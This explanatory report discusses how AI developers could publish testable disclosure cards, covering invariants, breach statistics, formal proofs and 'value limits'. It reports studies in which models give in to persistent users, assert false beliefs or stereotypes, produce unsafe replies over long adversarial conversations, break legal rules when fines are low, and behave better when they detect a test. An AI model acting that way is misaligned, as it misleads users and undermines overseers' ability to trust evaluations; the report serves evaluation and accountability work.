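Different testers can get very different results for the same model. A study listed by MATS, a research and training program in AI alignment, reports that GPT-4o violated OpenAI's Model Spec in 11.7% of cases, while OpenAI's own test implies a failure rate of 28%. The two tests used different prompts and probably different standards for what counts as a violation, so both figures could be right. But a card that gave only one figure, without describing the test, could make the model look fairly reliable or quite unreliable, depending on which figure it gave.

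The MATS study also found that violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this drop came from better training and how much from models detecting that they were being tested.

### A minimal label

Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, argues for much less disclosure than any of the proposals above. The label has six possible fields:

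- the date at which the model's training data ends
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service and similar policies
- scores on well-established, standardized benchmarks

Only developers of base models would have to publish the label. They would issue one with each new model and update it if they learned that something important had changed or was wrong. A startup that adapts someone else's model would be exempt, because it may not know how the original developer trained it. If lawmakers do require disclosures from such companies, Perault would limit them to facts the companies know, such as test results for their own versions.

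The proposal comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in keeping their obligations light. In its post, the firm openly states that it wants transparency rules that work for startups, and argues that some broader mandates would violate the US Constitution. Its argument about costs can still be right. A company with five employees and no lawyer will find a long disclosure much harder to produce than Google will, and a mistake in it could lead to a penalty.

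The label would be cheap to produce and easy to check, since a customer can look up a release date or repeat a public benchmark. But its fields leave out most of what a cautious buyer would ask about. A hospital could learn from the label that a transcription tool's base model supports Spanish, but not whether the tool sometimes invents sentences that nobody said. The company that built the tool on top of the model might not have to publish anything. Chan suspects that the opposite approach could be more useful. Companies that adapt models for a particular field know more about what the model should do there, so the public might learn more from their specs than from the original developer's.

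### What the proposals include and what they lack

The table compares the six proposals with a disclosure card. "Partly" means that a proposal has something similar that would need changes.

| Proposal | Invariants | Value limits | Correction record | Signature | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-Aware System Card | Partly: describes safeguards | No: estimates how likely each hazard is | Yes, but the example has no retest result | Yes | Yes |
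| Policy Card | Yes, as rules to allow, deny or escalate | No | Partly: violations trigger incident reports | No: stores a hash | Yes |
| Alignment Card | Partly: forbidden actions and escalation triggers | No: only names values | No | None in the sample | The sample gives only the protocol's version |
| Interrogatory model card | No | Partly: worst behaviors tried | Partly: a changelog | Optional confirmation by outsiders | Yes |
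| Chan's adherence reporting | Partly: some behaviors in specs are absolute | Partly: results for each behavior | Yes, without a retest | No | Regular updates |
| AI Model Facts | No | No | No: only a duty to keep the label correct | No | New label for each model |

Signatures are rare in existing proposals, although they would be fairly easy to add. StandICT.eu's *AI Disclosure* outlines one arrangement, in which a vendor sends its disclosure to a separate provider, which generates a signature and stores a hash of the disclosure.

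Mnemom's cards can work with A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different companies find and contact each other. Each A2A agent has an Agent Card that tells others where to reach it and what it can do. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that the operator can choose whether to sign this card, and the recipient can choose whether to check the signature. In Mnemom's example, the Agent Card refers to the Alignment Card only by its file name, so a signature on the Agent Card would cover the name but not the file's contents. Someone could delete "share credentials" from the Alignment Card's forbidden actions without invalidating the signature. Adding a hash of the Alignment Card to the signed Agent Card would let recipients detect such a change.

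A version number has a similar weakness, since a company can change a system without changing its number. *Safety cases we can check together*, another post on LessWrong, suggests including a hash in the ID of each deployed version of a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) would attach signed claims about training to the hash of the model file, so a buyer can confirm that the claims apply to the file they downloaded. Attested cards such as those in *LAMINATOR* also provide evidence that a stated calculation took place.

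The largest gap in the table is in the column for value limits. Chan's reports would come closest to filling it, but a compliance rate averages over many situations. For example, two assistants could each tell the truth in 90% of test conversations. One might fail at random, regardless of conversation length. The other might always be honest for the first 40 turns and then start to give in to users who keep pushing. A shop whose customers rarely write more than ten messages could use the second assistant with some confidence, but a service for long, emotional conversations probably shouldn't. None of the six proposals requires the developer to report the turn at which an assistant starts to fail.

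The proposals also leave most of the checking to the company that issues the card. Red Hat's team and Mnemom rely largely on software that the company can run itself. Mavračić allows for outside auditors but doesn't require them, and the interrogatory model card makes outside confirmation optional.

A company that wanted to issue a disclosure card today could still take most of the components from existing proposals. Red Hat's format provides a signed, versioned file with numbered faults, though the company would have to add retest results. It could write its invariants as Policy Card rules and link each test result to a dataset and script, as the LessWrong draft suggests. It would have to design its own entry for value limits, starting with which kinds of pressure to apply and how to decide that a value has given way.

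## Commitments that a test can refute

An invariant is only useful to outsiders if they can tell what a breach would look like. Its entry on the card therefore needs four things:

- the name and version of the deployed system
- the range of inputs it covers
- an observable event that counts as a breach
- a procedure for deciding borderline cases

If any of these is missing, the company could dismiss a complaint by saying that the customer used another version, that the rule was never meant for such a request, or that the answer wasn't a breach.

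Even the invented shop's refund rule, which looks precise, has borderline cases. The assistant might refund $300 twice on the same order or give $600 in store credit. A manager might approve a refund an hour after the money went out. The shop can settle such cases in a few lines, for example by counting all refunds on one order together, treating store credit as a refund, and requiring approval first.

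The card should also list exceptions, because a company that could grant them without listing them could excuse any breach by claiming one. Mavračić's *Policy Cards* requires every exception to a rule to include the approver's ID, a justification and a time limit.

### Rewriting "the assistant is honest"

A vague commitment usually needs several rounds of rewriting. Here is how the shop might go about it:

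| Draft | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| The assistant is honest. | Nobody knows which assistant to test, in which conversations, or what to look for. |
| Version 3.2 of the shop's assistant is honest. | A customer could ask it for a ghost story, which is untrue but not dishonest. |
| Version 3.2 is honest in English text conversations with customers about products in the shop's catalog. | Readers can disagree about whether "This kettle is very reliable" is dishonest. |
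| In those conversations, version 3.2 never states or implies that a product has no known defect if the shop's defect list contains one. | "Implies" leaves room for dispute. |
| The same text, plus: two reviewers from outside the shop read any disputed reply next to that day's defect list, and decide whether an ordinary customer would conclude that the product has no known defect. If they disagree, a third reviewer decides. | None of the four parts is missing. |

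The final version is much narrower than the first. It doesn't cover prices, delivery dates or warranties, which would need their own entries. It also replaces honesty with a comparison between a reply and the shop's list of defects, because honesty depends on what a speaker believes, which a transcript doesn't show. If the shop stops recording defects, its assistant can mislead customers without breaching the commitment, so the card should also commit the shop to keeping the list up to date.

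A test's procedure for borderline cases can change its result a great deal. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them to judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. The responses were to requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Some readers would call that paragraph a lie, while others would see it as the user's own sales pitch.

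Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Agreement among the three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team then looked at scenarios where the OpenAI models' answers differed most. By majority vote, all five models failed in 9.7% of these scenarios. For the same responses, the figure was 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

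These scenarios were deliberately difficult, so judges would probably agree more often about a narrow rule on kettles. The shop can test this before it publishes the card. OpenAI has a good standard for its own rules: one reader should be able to write an answer that a second reader can clearly judge as following or breaking the rule. Guo and Wolfe tested the short grading guides for their test prompts in a similar way. They wrote hypothetical responses, had people label each one as compliant or not, and checked whether the guide led to the same verdict. When it didn't, they investigated whether the guide, the automated grader or the human label was wrong. The shop could also print a few labeled replies on its card, much as Ahmed and colleagues gave their judges good and bad examples for each statement.

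Some commitments that developers have made would need rewriting before a test could refute them. For instance, OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. To refute this, an outsider would have to see the system message and establish why OpenAI wrote it. The commitment might be more testable if OpenAI promised that no system message in ChatGPT tells the model to favor a particular company, party or product, and let an auditor read the messages.

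### One breach is enough

One conversation in which version 3.2 denies a known defect refutes the shop's invariant, but no number of clean conversations can prove it, because the next one might contain a breach. Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a mathematical proof makes a claim about all cases, whereas a test can only establish that some case exists.

An auditor needs a reliable record of the breach. Anyone can fake a screenshot, and sending the same message again may produce a good answer, because a model's replies are partly random. The invariant would still be false, since one breach is enough to refute "never". The shop could give customers a signed copy of each conversation, which they could later show to an auditor.

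After a breach, the company will probably fix the system or publish a new card with narrower wording. The narrower wording may be more accurate rather than evasive. Because both cards have signatures and version numbers, readers can compare them and see what the company no longer promises.

### Software rules, model conduct and rates

How an auditor should check an invariant depends on what makes it true.

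Ordinary software can enforce some invariants from outside the model. The refund rule is an example if the payment software refuses every refund above $500 that has no approval. A customer might talk the assistant into promising $900, but the software won't send the money. An auditor can read the code, try refunds of $500.00 and $500.01, and look for other ways to send money, such as a gift card tool that skips the check. The auditor should also check who can add approvals, because if the assistant can, it could approve its own refunds.

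For rules like this, an auditor can also check every past case. With the payment records, an auditor can go through every refund of the past year instead of estimating from a sample. *Missing data as data* points out that a count of zero is stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly everyone.

The invariant about defects concerns the model's own conduct. No ordinary program can reliably tell whether a sentence implies that a kettle has no faults, so the shop can't block these breaches the way it blocks refunds. A second model could check each reply before it goes out, but it would also make mistakes. The main evidence therefore has to come from testing, which misses some breaches. OpenAI acknowledges that real use includes many rare situations that only show up at scale.

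A company that expects occasional failures can commit to a rate. The shop might write that version 3.2 denies a known defect in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations about defective products. The system must never exceed that rate.

One breach doesn't refute a rate, so the card should state in advance how many would. Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of 10,000 such conversations. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the auditor will find one breach on average, but will find three or more about 8% of the time and four or more about 2% of the time. The shop could therefore agree that four or more breaches in 10,000 conversations refute the claim. Without an agreed number, the two sides could dispute whether a result was just bad luck.

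### What a clean test result allows

If the shop runs 3,000 test conversations about defective products and finds no breach, the result limits how often breaches can plausibly happen, but it doesn't prove that they never do.

Call the chance of a breach in one conversation *p*, and assume that the conversations are independent. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* conversations in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The question is how large *p* could be before a clean run becomes surprising. Statisticians often set that point at 5%:

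(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 clean tests, *p* could still be about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. In a service that handles a million such conversations a day, that would mean 1,000 daily breaches. The invented card's retest used only 300 questions about returns, so the assistant could still be making up a policy in 1% of its answers.

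Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no case of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the rule, but warns that it can suggest a higher frequency for an unobserved side effect than the true one. Likewise, 1,000 breaches a day is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero.

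The 5% is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* generalizes the formula to other levels. For 99% confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives about 4.6/*n*.

| Highest breach rate to rule out | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence | Breaches a day at that rate, in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 10,000 |
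| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10 |

To show that breaches happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, the shop would need 300,000 tests without a breach. If it found one breach, it would need about 474,000 tests in total, with no further breach. A person who spent two minutes on each conversation would need 10,000 hours to read 300,000 of them, so in practice a model would have to do most of the grading.

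A grader that misses breaches makes the result look better than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug studies that found no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and the same question applies to the grader. If the shop's grader catches only half of all breaches, the limit after 3,000 clean tests doubles to 0.2%, or 2,000 breaches a day.

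The tests also have to be independent. If the shop sends the same 300 questions ten times each, it has run 3,000 tests, but the repeats add little information, and the real limit may be closer to 1% than to 0.1%. The limit for a subgroup depends on the number of tests in that subgroup. If 100 of the 3,000 conversations are in Spanish, the shop can rule out only breach rates above about 3% for Spanish speakers.

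Selective reporting can invalidate the formula. An assistant with a true breach rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a breach. A company that runs 14 such batches and publishes only the best one has a slightly better than even chance of reporting no breaches. A company can largely remove the suspicion of selective reporting by announcing the number of tests beforehand and reporting every batch.

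Even an honestly reported limit of 3/*n* holds only for conversations like the ones in the test, and people who search for breaches don't write typical conversations. For example, an odd phrase might make the assistant deny any defect but come up by chance in only one in ten million conversations. A test of 300,000 typical conversations has only a 3% chance of including it. If somebody posts the phrase online and 5,000 people try it in one day, the breach rate that day is 0.5%, which is 500 times the limit that the shop's tests supported.

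Attackers can also succeed through persistence. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a program that makes 100,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The shop could hire skilled people to attack the assistant and report how many hours they spent and what they found. Their report would be useful evidence, but it can't be converted into a breach rate, because the next attacker may have a better idea. Models that behave better when they recognize a test cause a similar problem.

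### What formal proof adds

For software around the model, a company can sometimes replace testing with a formal proof, a mathematical argument that a program has a certain property for every input in a stated range. Until recently, most software was far too much work to verify this way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take years of expert effort.

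In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specializes in formal methods, announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. They started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. They restated the aim of these tests as a claim about every input, and Claude wrote the proofs. A small program called the Rocq kernel then checked the proofs step by step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

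EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that no input under 64 MB can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in any of 239 test programs built from the libraries. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the project took a few weeks and the proofs run to 180 million lines.

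OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the work also found hundreds of bugs that the earlier random tests had missed. One was a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory. These bugs show that software with a long record of passed tests can still contain many undiscovered flaws.

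The proofs assume that each program runs on a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't cover problems caused by concurrent threads or faulty hardware. The libraries may also have bugs that don't cause a crash, such as returning the wrong answer. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved about a particular program instead of talking about "formally verified software".

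A proof of the shop's refund rule would show that the payment software never sends more than $500 without an approval on file, whatever the request. Testing can't establish this. The card could give the hash of the payment program, the exact property proved, and the proof's assumptions, such as that only managers can record approvals and that money can leave the shop only through this program.

Someone still has to get the property and the assumptions right. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that writing the specification is the hard part now that AI has made proofs easier to produce. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's system wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines describing the processor and the properties to prove, and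 an error in those lines could undermine the result. A refund rule would need far fewer such lines, but if they omitted a gift card tool, even a flawless proof could be irrelevant.

Formal proof doesn't cover a model's general conduct, mainly because nobody can write the specification. One could try to prove that a model's software never crashes, or that a filter blocks every message containing a certain phrase, but no formula defines when a sentence misleads a customer. Keles compares software to a car, where the engine has clear requirements but the comfort of the seat depends on guidelines, taste and what users want. A chatbot's conversation is much more like the seat. Models are also much larger. Their behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, whereas OpenNET puts a program in Anthropic's project at around 18,000 instructions.

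A company can sometimes make a commitment easier to verify by enforcing it outside the model. For example, a shop might promise that its assistant never tells one customer another's address. Checking this through the model's behavior would take an enormous number of tests, and a clever user might still get the model to break the promise. But if the shop gives the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's records, it can't look up anyone else's address, whatever the customer writes. The access rule is simple enough that it might be feasible to prove that it works.

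### Would companies write vaguer commitments?

Chan worries that developers could make their specs vaguer to get better scores, or leave out behaviors they expect to have trouble with. The same concern applies to disclosure cards. A developer that promises its assistant will "never" lie and then breaks that promise will look worse than a competitor that only "aims to be honest", even if the competitor's assistant lies more often.

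Chan presents this as a possibility and gives no examples. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published model specs, so there was little to observe. But the incentive exists, and lawyers will probably reinforce it.

Chan's own reply is that developers might keep working on the difficult behaviors internally and describe them publicly once they succeed. Some developers may do this, but outsiders could not tell which ones.

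Vague rules also make work harder for the developer's own engineers. According to Zhang and colleagues, an ambiguous spec gives a model inconsistent signals during training, and OpenAI uses its spec to design tests and diagnose incidents. But a company could keep a precise version in-house and publish a vague one, so this problem alone won't keep public commitments precise.

The format of the disclosure card is a better defense. If every invariant must name a system, a range of inputs, a breach and a procedure, any reader can see that "aims to be honest" leaves most of the form empty. Rates also help, because a company that can't honestly promise "never" can still promise "at most 1 in 10,000" instead of using vague language. Readers would have to accept that an honest rate above zero can be a better sign than an untested "never".

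Omission is harder to prevent. A company can fill in all four parts for trivial promises and write nothing about the difficult ones. Buyers or an industry body could respond by asking companies to address a standard list of topics for each type of product, with "no commitment" as an allowed answer. A hospital comparing two transcription tools would then see that one company promises never to add sentences that nobody spoke, while the other makes no such commitment.

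## Recording where a system's values give way

An invariant suits a promise a company expects its system to keep every time. But with many values, such as honesty toward a customer who hopes for good news, even a well-made assistant will sometimes fail. A value limit is the tested point at which the system stops acting on such a value. It allows for some failures and helps readers judge when failures become common.

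Developers already make a similar distinction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude contrasts clear rules with good judgment that adapts to the context. OpenAI separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. Hard rules are natural candidates for invariants, while defaults usually fit better as value limits. Some defaults are supposed to shift, though. OpenAI wants its models to infer the right tone from context, but to depart from truthfulness only on an explicit instruction. So a model has reached a value limit if it starts to endorse a user's false beliefs after 20 turns, but not if it only becomes chatty.

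A value limit also differs from a capability limit, where the system is unable to do what the value requires. Suppose the shop's assistant stops mentioning a kettle's defect late in a long conversation. It may be giving in to a customer who wants reassurance. Or the conversation may have grown so long that the defect list no longer fits into the text the model can process at once, which would be a capability limit. To tell the two apart, testers can run equally long conversations without the pressure. If the assistant still mentions the defect, length alone doesn't explain the omission.

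### How to measure a limit

Testers choose one value and define what counts as acting on it. They then choose one kind of pressure, such as a longer conversation, a conflicting instruction or a competing value, and vary only that. Because a model's replies are partly random, they run many trials at each level of pressure and report how often the model acted on the value, with a margin of error.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, apply this method strictly to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They replayed short exchanges in which a model answers a question, the user pushes back in one line, and the model answers again. For comparison, they ran the same exchanges without the pushback. Models sometimes change their answers anyway. On some arithmetic questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when the user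 just asked again. Without the comparison, those changes would have looked like effects of the pushback.

Testers commonly measure the effect of conversation length in two ways. They can follow each conversation until the model gives way and record the turn, which *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) calls the "Turn of Flip". Or they can run separate conversations of fixed lengths that all end with the same kind of question, as in *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), which used lengths of 1 to 21 turns. The first method takes fewer conversations, but the share that has failed can only rise with length, whereas with fixed lengths testers could also see a model recover.

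### The shop's results

The shop's first card reported that the assistant disclosed known defects in test conversations of up to 60 turns, but not how many conversations the testers ran. Suppose the shop now tests version 3.2 properly. A simulated customer keeps asking for reassurance about a product and, at the end, asks whether it has any known defects. The shop runs 200 conversations at each of three lengths, with these invented results:

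| Length | Assistant named the defect | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 200 of 200 | 100% | 98.1% to 100% |
| 30 turns | 191 of 200 | 95.5% | 91.7% to 97.6% |
| 60 turns | 162 of 200 | 81% | 75.0% to 85.8% |

The interval contains every true rate that fits the result reasonably well. If the true rate is *p*, the rate measured in *n* conversations will usually fall within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

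of it. At 60 turns, the measured rate is 0.81. For *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 200, the formula gives 0.06, which is exactly the distance from 0.75 to 0.81, so 75% is the lowest true rate in the interval. Statisticians call this a Wilson interval. For the clean result at 10 turns, it gives a slightly more cautious limit than the 3/*n* rule.

Small tests can miss a problem of this size. An assistant that fails in 19% of long conversations has a 12% chance of passing ten of them without a failure, which could explain the shop's first card.

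The shop should set a standard before the test, because what the card may claim depends on it. Suppose the assistant must name the defect at least 95% of the time. It meets this standard at 10 turns, where the whole interval lies above 95%, and fails it at 60 turns. The result at 30 turns is undecided, because the measured rate is 95.5% but the true rate could be as low as 91.7%. If the assistant gets steadily worse as conversations get longer, its limit lies between 10 and 60 turns, and the shop would need more tests to narrow that range.

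With a standard of 90%, the assistant would pass at 30 turns as well. A shop that chose its standard after seeing the results could advertise a limit three times as long. The card should therefore print the counts as well as the verdict:

> This test measured whether the assistant names known defects when asked, even when a simulated customer repeatedly asks for reassurance. It did so in 200 of 200 trials at 10 turns, 191 of 200 at 30, and 162 of 200 at 60. The standard, set before testing, was 95%. The assistant met it at 10 turns, the result at 30 was undecided, and it fell short at 60. The test did not cover longer conversations or other kinds of pressure.

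The card also has to define a turn, since some researchers count a user's message and the reply as one turn, which would halve all of these lengths.

### Long conversations

The closest existing experiment to a test of value limits is *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models hold a correct position against a user who is wrong and won't give up. It used 100 questions that contain a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 that take a stereotype for granted. Another AI model played the user and made a new argument in every round, for up to 25 rounds of message and reply. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the false belief or stereotype as a general truth.

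| Model | False assumptions: collapsed within 5 rounds | Within 25 rounds | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 rounds | Within 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of questions that a model got wrong from the start.

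A five-round test would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses. But these totals can only rise, so they don't show that each additional round is more likely to cause a collapse than the last. Of the 75 conversations about false assumptions in which Terra hadn't collapsed after five rounds, it collapsed in 20, or 27%, during the next five. Of the 42 in which it hadn't collapsed after 20 rounds, it collapsed in 7, or 17%, during the last five. The risk may have fallen because the remaining questions were the ones Terra was surest about.

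Many of these failures look like value limits rather than capability limits. Tang and her co-authors could read some of the reasoning that three of the four models wrote before replying. For each of these models, that reasoning still contained the correct fact in at least half of the collapses they examined. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply did not contain the correction.

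The strength of the pressure also depends on who applies it. When the team replaced the simulated user with fixed scripts, DeepSeek's collapse rate after five rounds fell from 50% to 20%. Across all the models, emotional appeals weakened a model's position in 44% of the rounds that used them, compared with 20% for flawed logical arguments. A result such as "holds for 25 rounds" therefore means little unless the card also describes the arguments used.

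Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, used longer conversations of about 100 messages. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and one about weapons. The models' first replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time. This fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the 51st. In some conversations, the simulated user's messages later became milder while the replies kept getting worse, which suggests that a model's earlier concessions affect its later replies. The evidence is limited, however, because the study covered only two requests and no person checked the automated safety labels.

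In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), when a model's first reply violated a requirement, about 68% of its replies in each of the next three rounds did too. For such a model, improving the first reply would help more than limiting conversation length.

### Conflicting instructions and values

A single sentence can have as much effect as a long argument. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models played a company's purchasing assistant. The law required the company to use suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions simply stated that the law required certified suppliers, ten of the models complied every time.

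The researchers then changed one thing at a time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was only $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, while Grok 4.1 Fast still complied every time. When they instead described the regulation in neutral terms, without the word "requires", Grok's compliance fell to 60%. This drop is harder to interpret because neutral wording leaves more room to read the rule as optional. Still, a card that reported only the audit and fine test would make Grok look completely reliable.

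*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that used comments in computer code to put pressure on coding agents. In one experiment, the instructions told the agents to save time by skipping a security check, while the comments urged them to keep it. By the ninth of 12 tasks, GPT-5 mini was disobeying the instructions in all ten runs, though with so few runs, the true rate of disobedience could be as low as 72%. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which value the card names, because the agent disobeyed its instructions but kept the security check.

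Where a system's values give way also depends on its exact instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini struggled to stick to its goal in a trading simulation under one set of instructions, but stuck to it consistently once the researchers stated the requirement more explicitly. A value limit therefore applies only to the deployed system that was tested, and the shop would have to repeat its test after rewriting the assistant's instructions.

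Asking a model about its values is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire and then 1,440 concrete dilemmas. Tradition and care for people close by ranked higher in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity and power ranked lower for nine.

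Sometimes no answer can satisfy every stated principle. Zhang and colleagues stress-tested OpenAI's Model Spec using five OpenAI models. All five broke the spec in the same scenario over 13 times as often when their answers differed most as when their answers were similar. Some of these shared failures came from contradictions in the spec.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split the Model Spec into 405 rules and had an AI model search related rules for such contradictions. It flagged 13, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains an error, and wants only code back. Under one rule, the model should not change anything the user didn't ask it to change, but under another, the code should run. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began discussing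 the cases internally. A value limit avoids this problem if the card states which value takes priority.

### Who grades the answers

The accuracy of a value limit depends on the grading behind it. In the *SPINE* experiment, a person checked 100 of the replies and agreed with the AI grader on 88% of them. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the models tested. In a separate study, OpenAI found that members of the public agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked answers according to the Model Spec.

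Grading errors matter most when a system does well. A grader that wrongly fails 2% of good replies would report about four failures in 200 conversations even for a perfect assistant. The shop could have people read every reply the grader fails, plus a random sample of those it passes. It could also choose a value that needs less interpretation. Saebo and colleagues designed their tasks so that a simple text search could detect most violations, and found this more reliable than an AI grader.

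Graders can also follow the wording of a rule too closely. Ahmed and colleagues found that AI graders marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. The rule is meant to prevent imminent harm, but its wording calls for generic advice and a disclaimer. The low scores made the models look less willing to help in an emergency than they were.

The testers' definition of failure can also change the result. Tang and colleagues did not count it as a collapse when a model advised a traveler to act as if everyone in a country were a thief, because the model never asserted the stereotype outright. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports slightly lower rates of deception than the system card did, because Apollo had since adopted a stricter definition in one of its tests.

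A model is sometimes right to change its answer. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes an earlier test in which the user never offers a good reason to do so, which means a stubborn model gets the same score as a principled one. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation under several kinds of pushback, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion. A single rate of changed answers would count both models as giving way. The shop's test avoids this problem because the kettle is defective whatever the customer argues.

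### Whether a limit holds in use

Models can sometimes recognize a test, for instance because the scenario is unusually tidy. If they behave better when they recognize one, the measured limit will overstate how well their values hold up. Chan expects this to make testing harder as models become more aware of their situation.

More realistic tests help somewhat. Okamoto and her co-authors therefore placed their purchasing assistant in a simulated workplace chat. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply. OpenAI acknowledges that users' habits change and that it can't perfectly reconstruct the original conditions. The method also can't show how a conversation would have developed if the new model had written every reply.

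The best check is the post-release reporting that Chan proposes. The shop could grade a sample of real conversations every month and publish the grades next to its test results. If customers' 10-turn conversations scored clearly worse than the simulated ones, readers would know not to trust the test.

Tests can also make a system look worse than it is in ordinary use. The simulated users in the *SPINE* experiment could never change their minds, and few real customers would argue about traffic lights for 25 rounds. A value limit describes what the system does under a given pressure, so a buyer still has to estimate how often their own users will apply that pressure.

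### Whether publishing a limit helps attackers

If a card reports that a system gives way after 30 turns of emotional appeals, an attacker learns what to try and how long to keep going. Saebo and colleagues warn that someone with access to a company's code could invent security concerns to make an agent ignore its instructions. Chan similarly argues that publishing the metrics developers monitor could help attackers get around safety filters.

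The risk of disclosing where a value gives way depends on the value. Few people would want a shop's assistant to hide a defect from them, but many might want help with a weapon. For sensitive topics, Salmani and Lewis reached a reasonable compromise by publishing their method and overall results but withholding the harmful requests, unsafe replies and full conversations. A disclosure card could likewise state the type of pressure and how often the system gave way, and reserve the exact wording for auditors.

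Keeping the limit itself secret would protect less than it seems to. Tang and colleagues found the weaknesses of four commercial models with persistent arguments in ordinary language, and a determined attacker could do the same. A hospital or small business is much less likely to run thousands of test conversations before buying a product, so secrecy would probably hurt these buyers more than attackers.

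A company that knows its system's limit can also design around it. The shop could hand each conversation to a person after 10 turns. Ordinary software can enforce that cutoff, so the shop could list it on the card as an invariant.

### What 95% means across developers

A claim of "95% adherence" has no fixed meaning, because developers choose their own values, questions and graders. Their scales differ too, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's can't sensibly be converted into each other. OpenAI reports the percentage of test prompts on which a model complies with its spec. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of Anthropic's method, describes scores from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions, where 0 can mean competent but unremarkable work.

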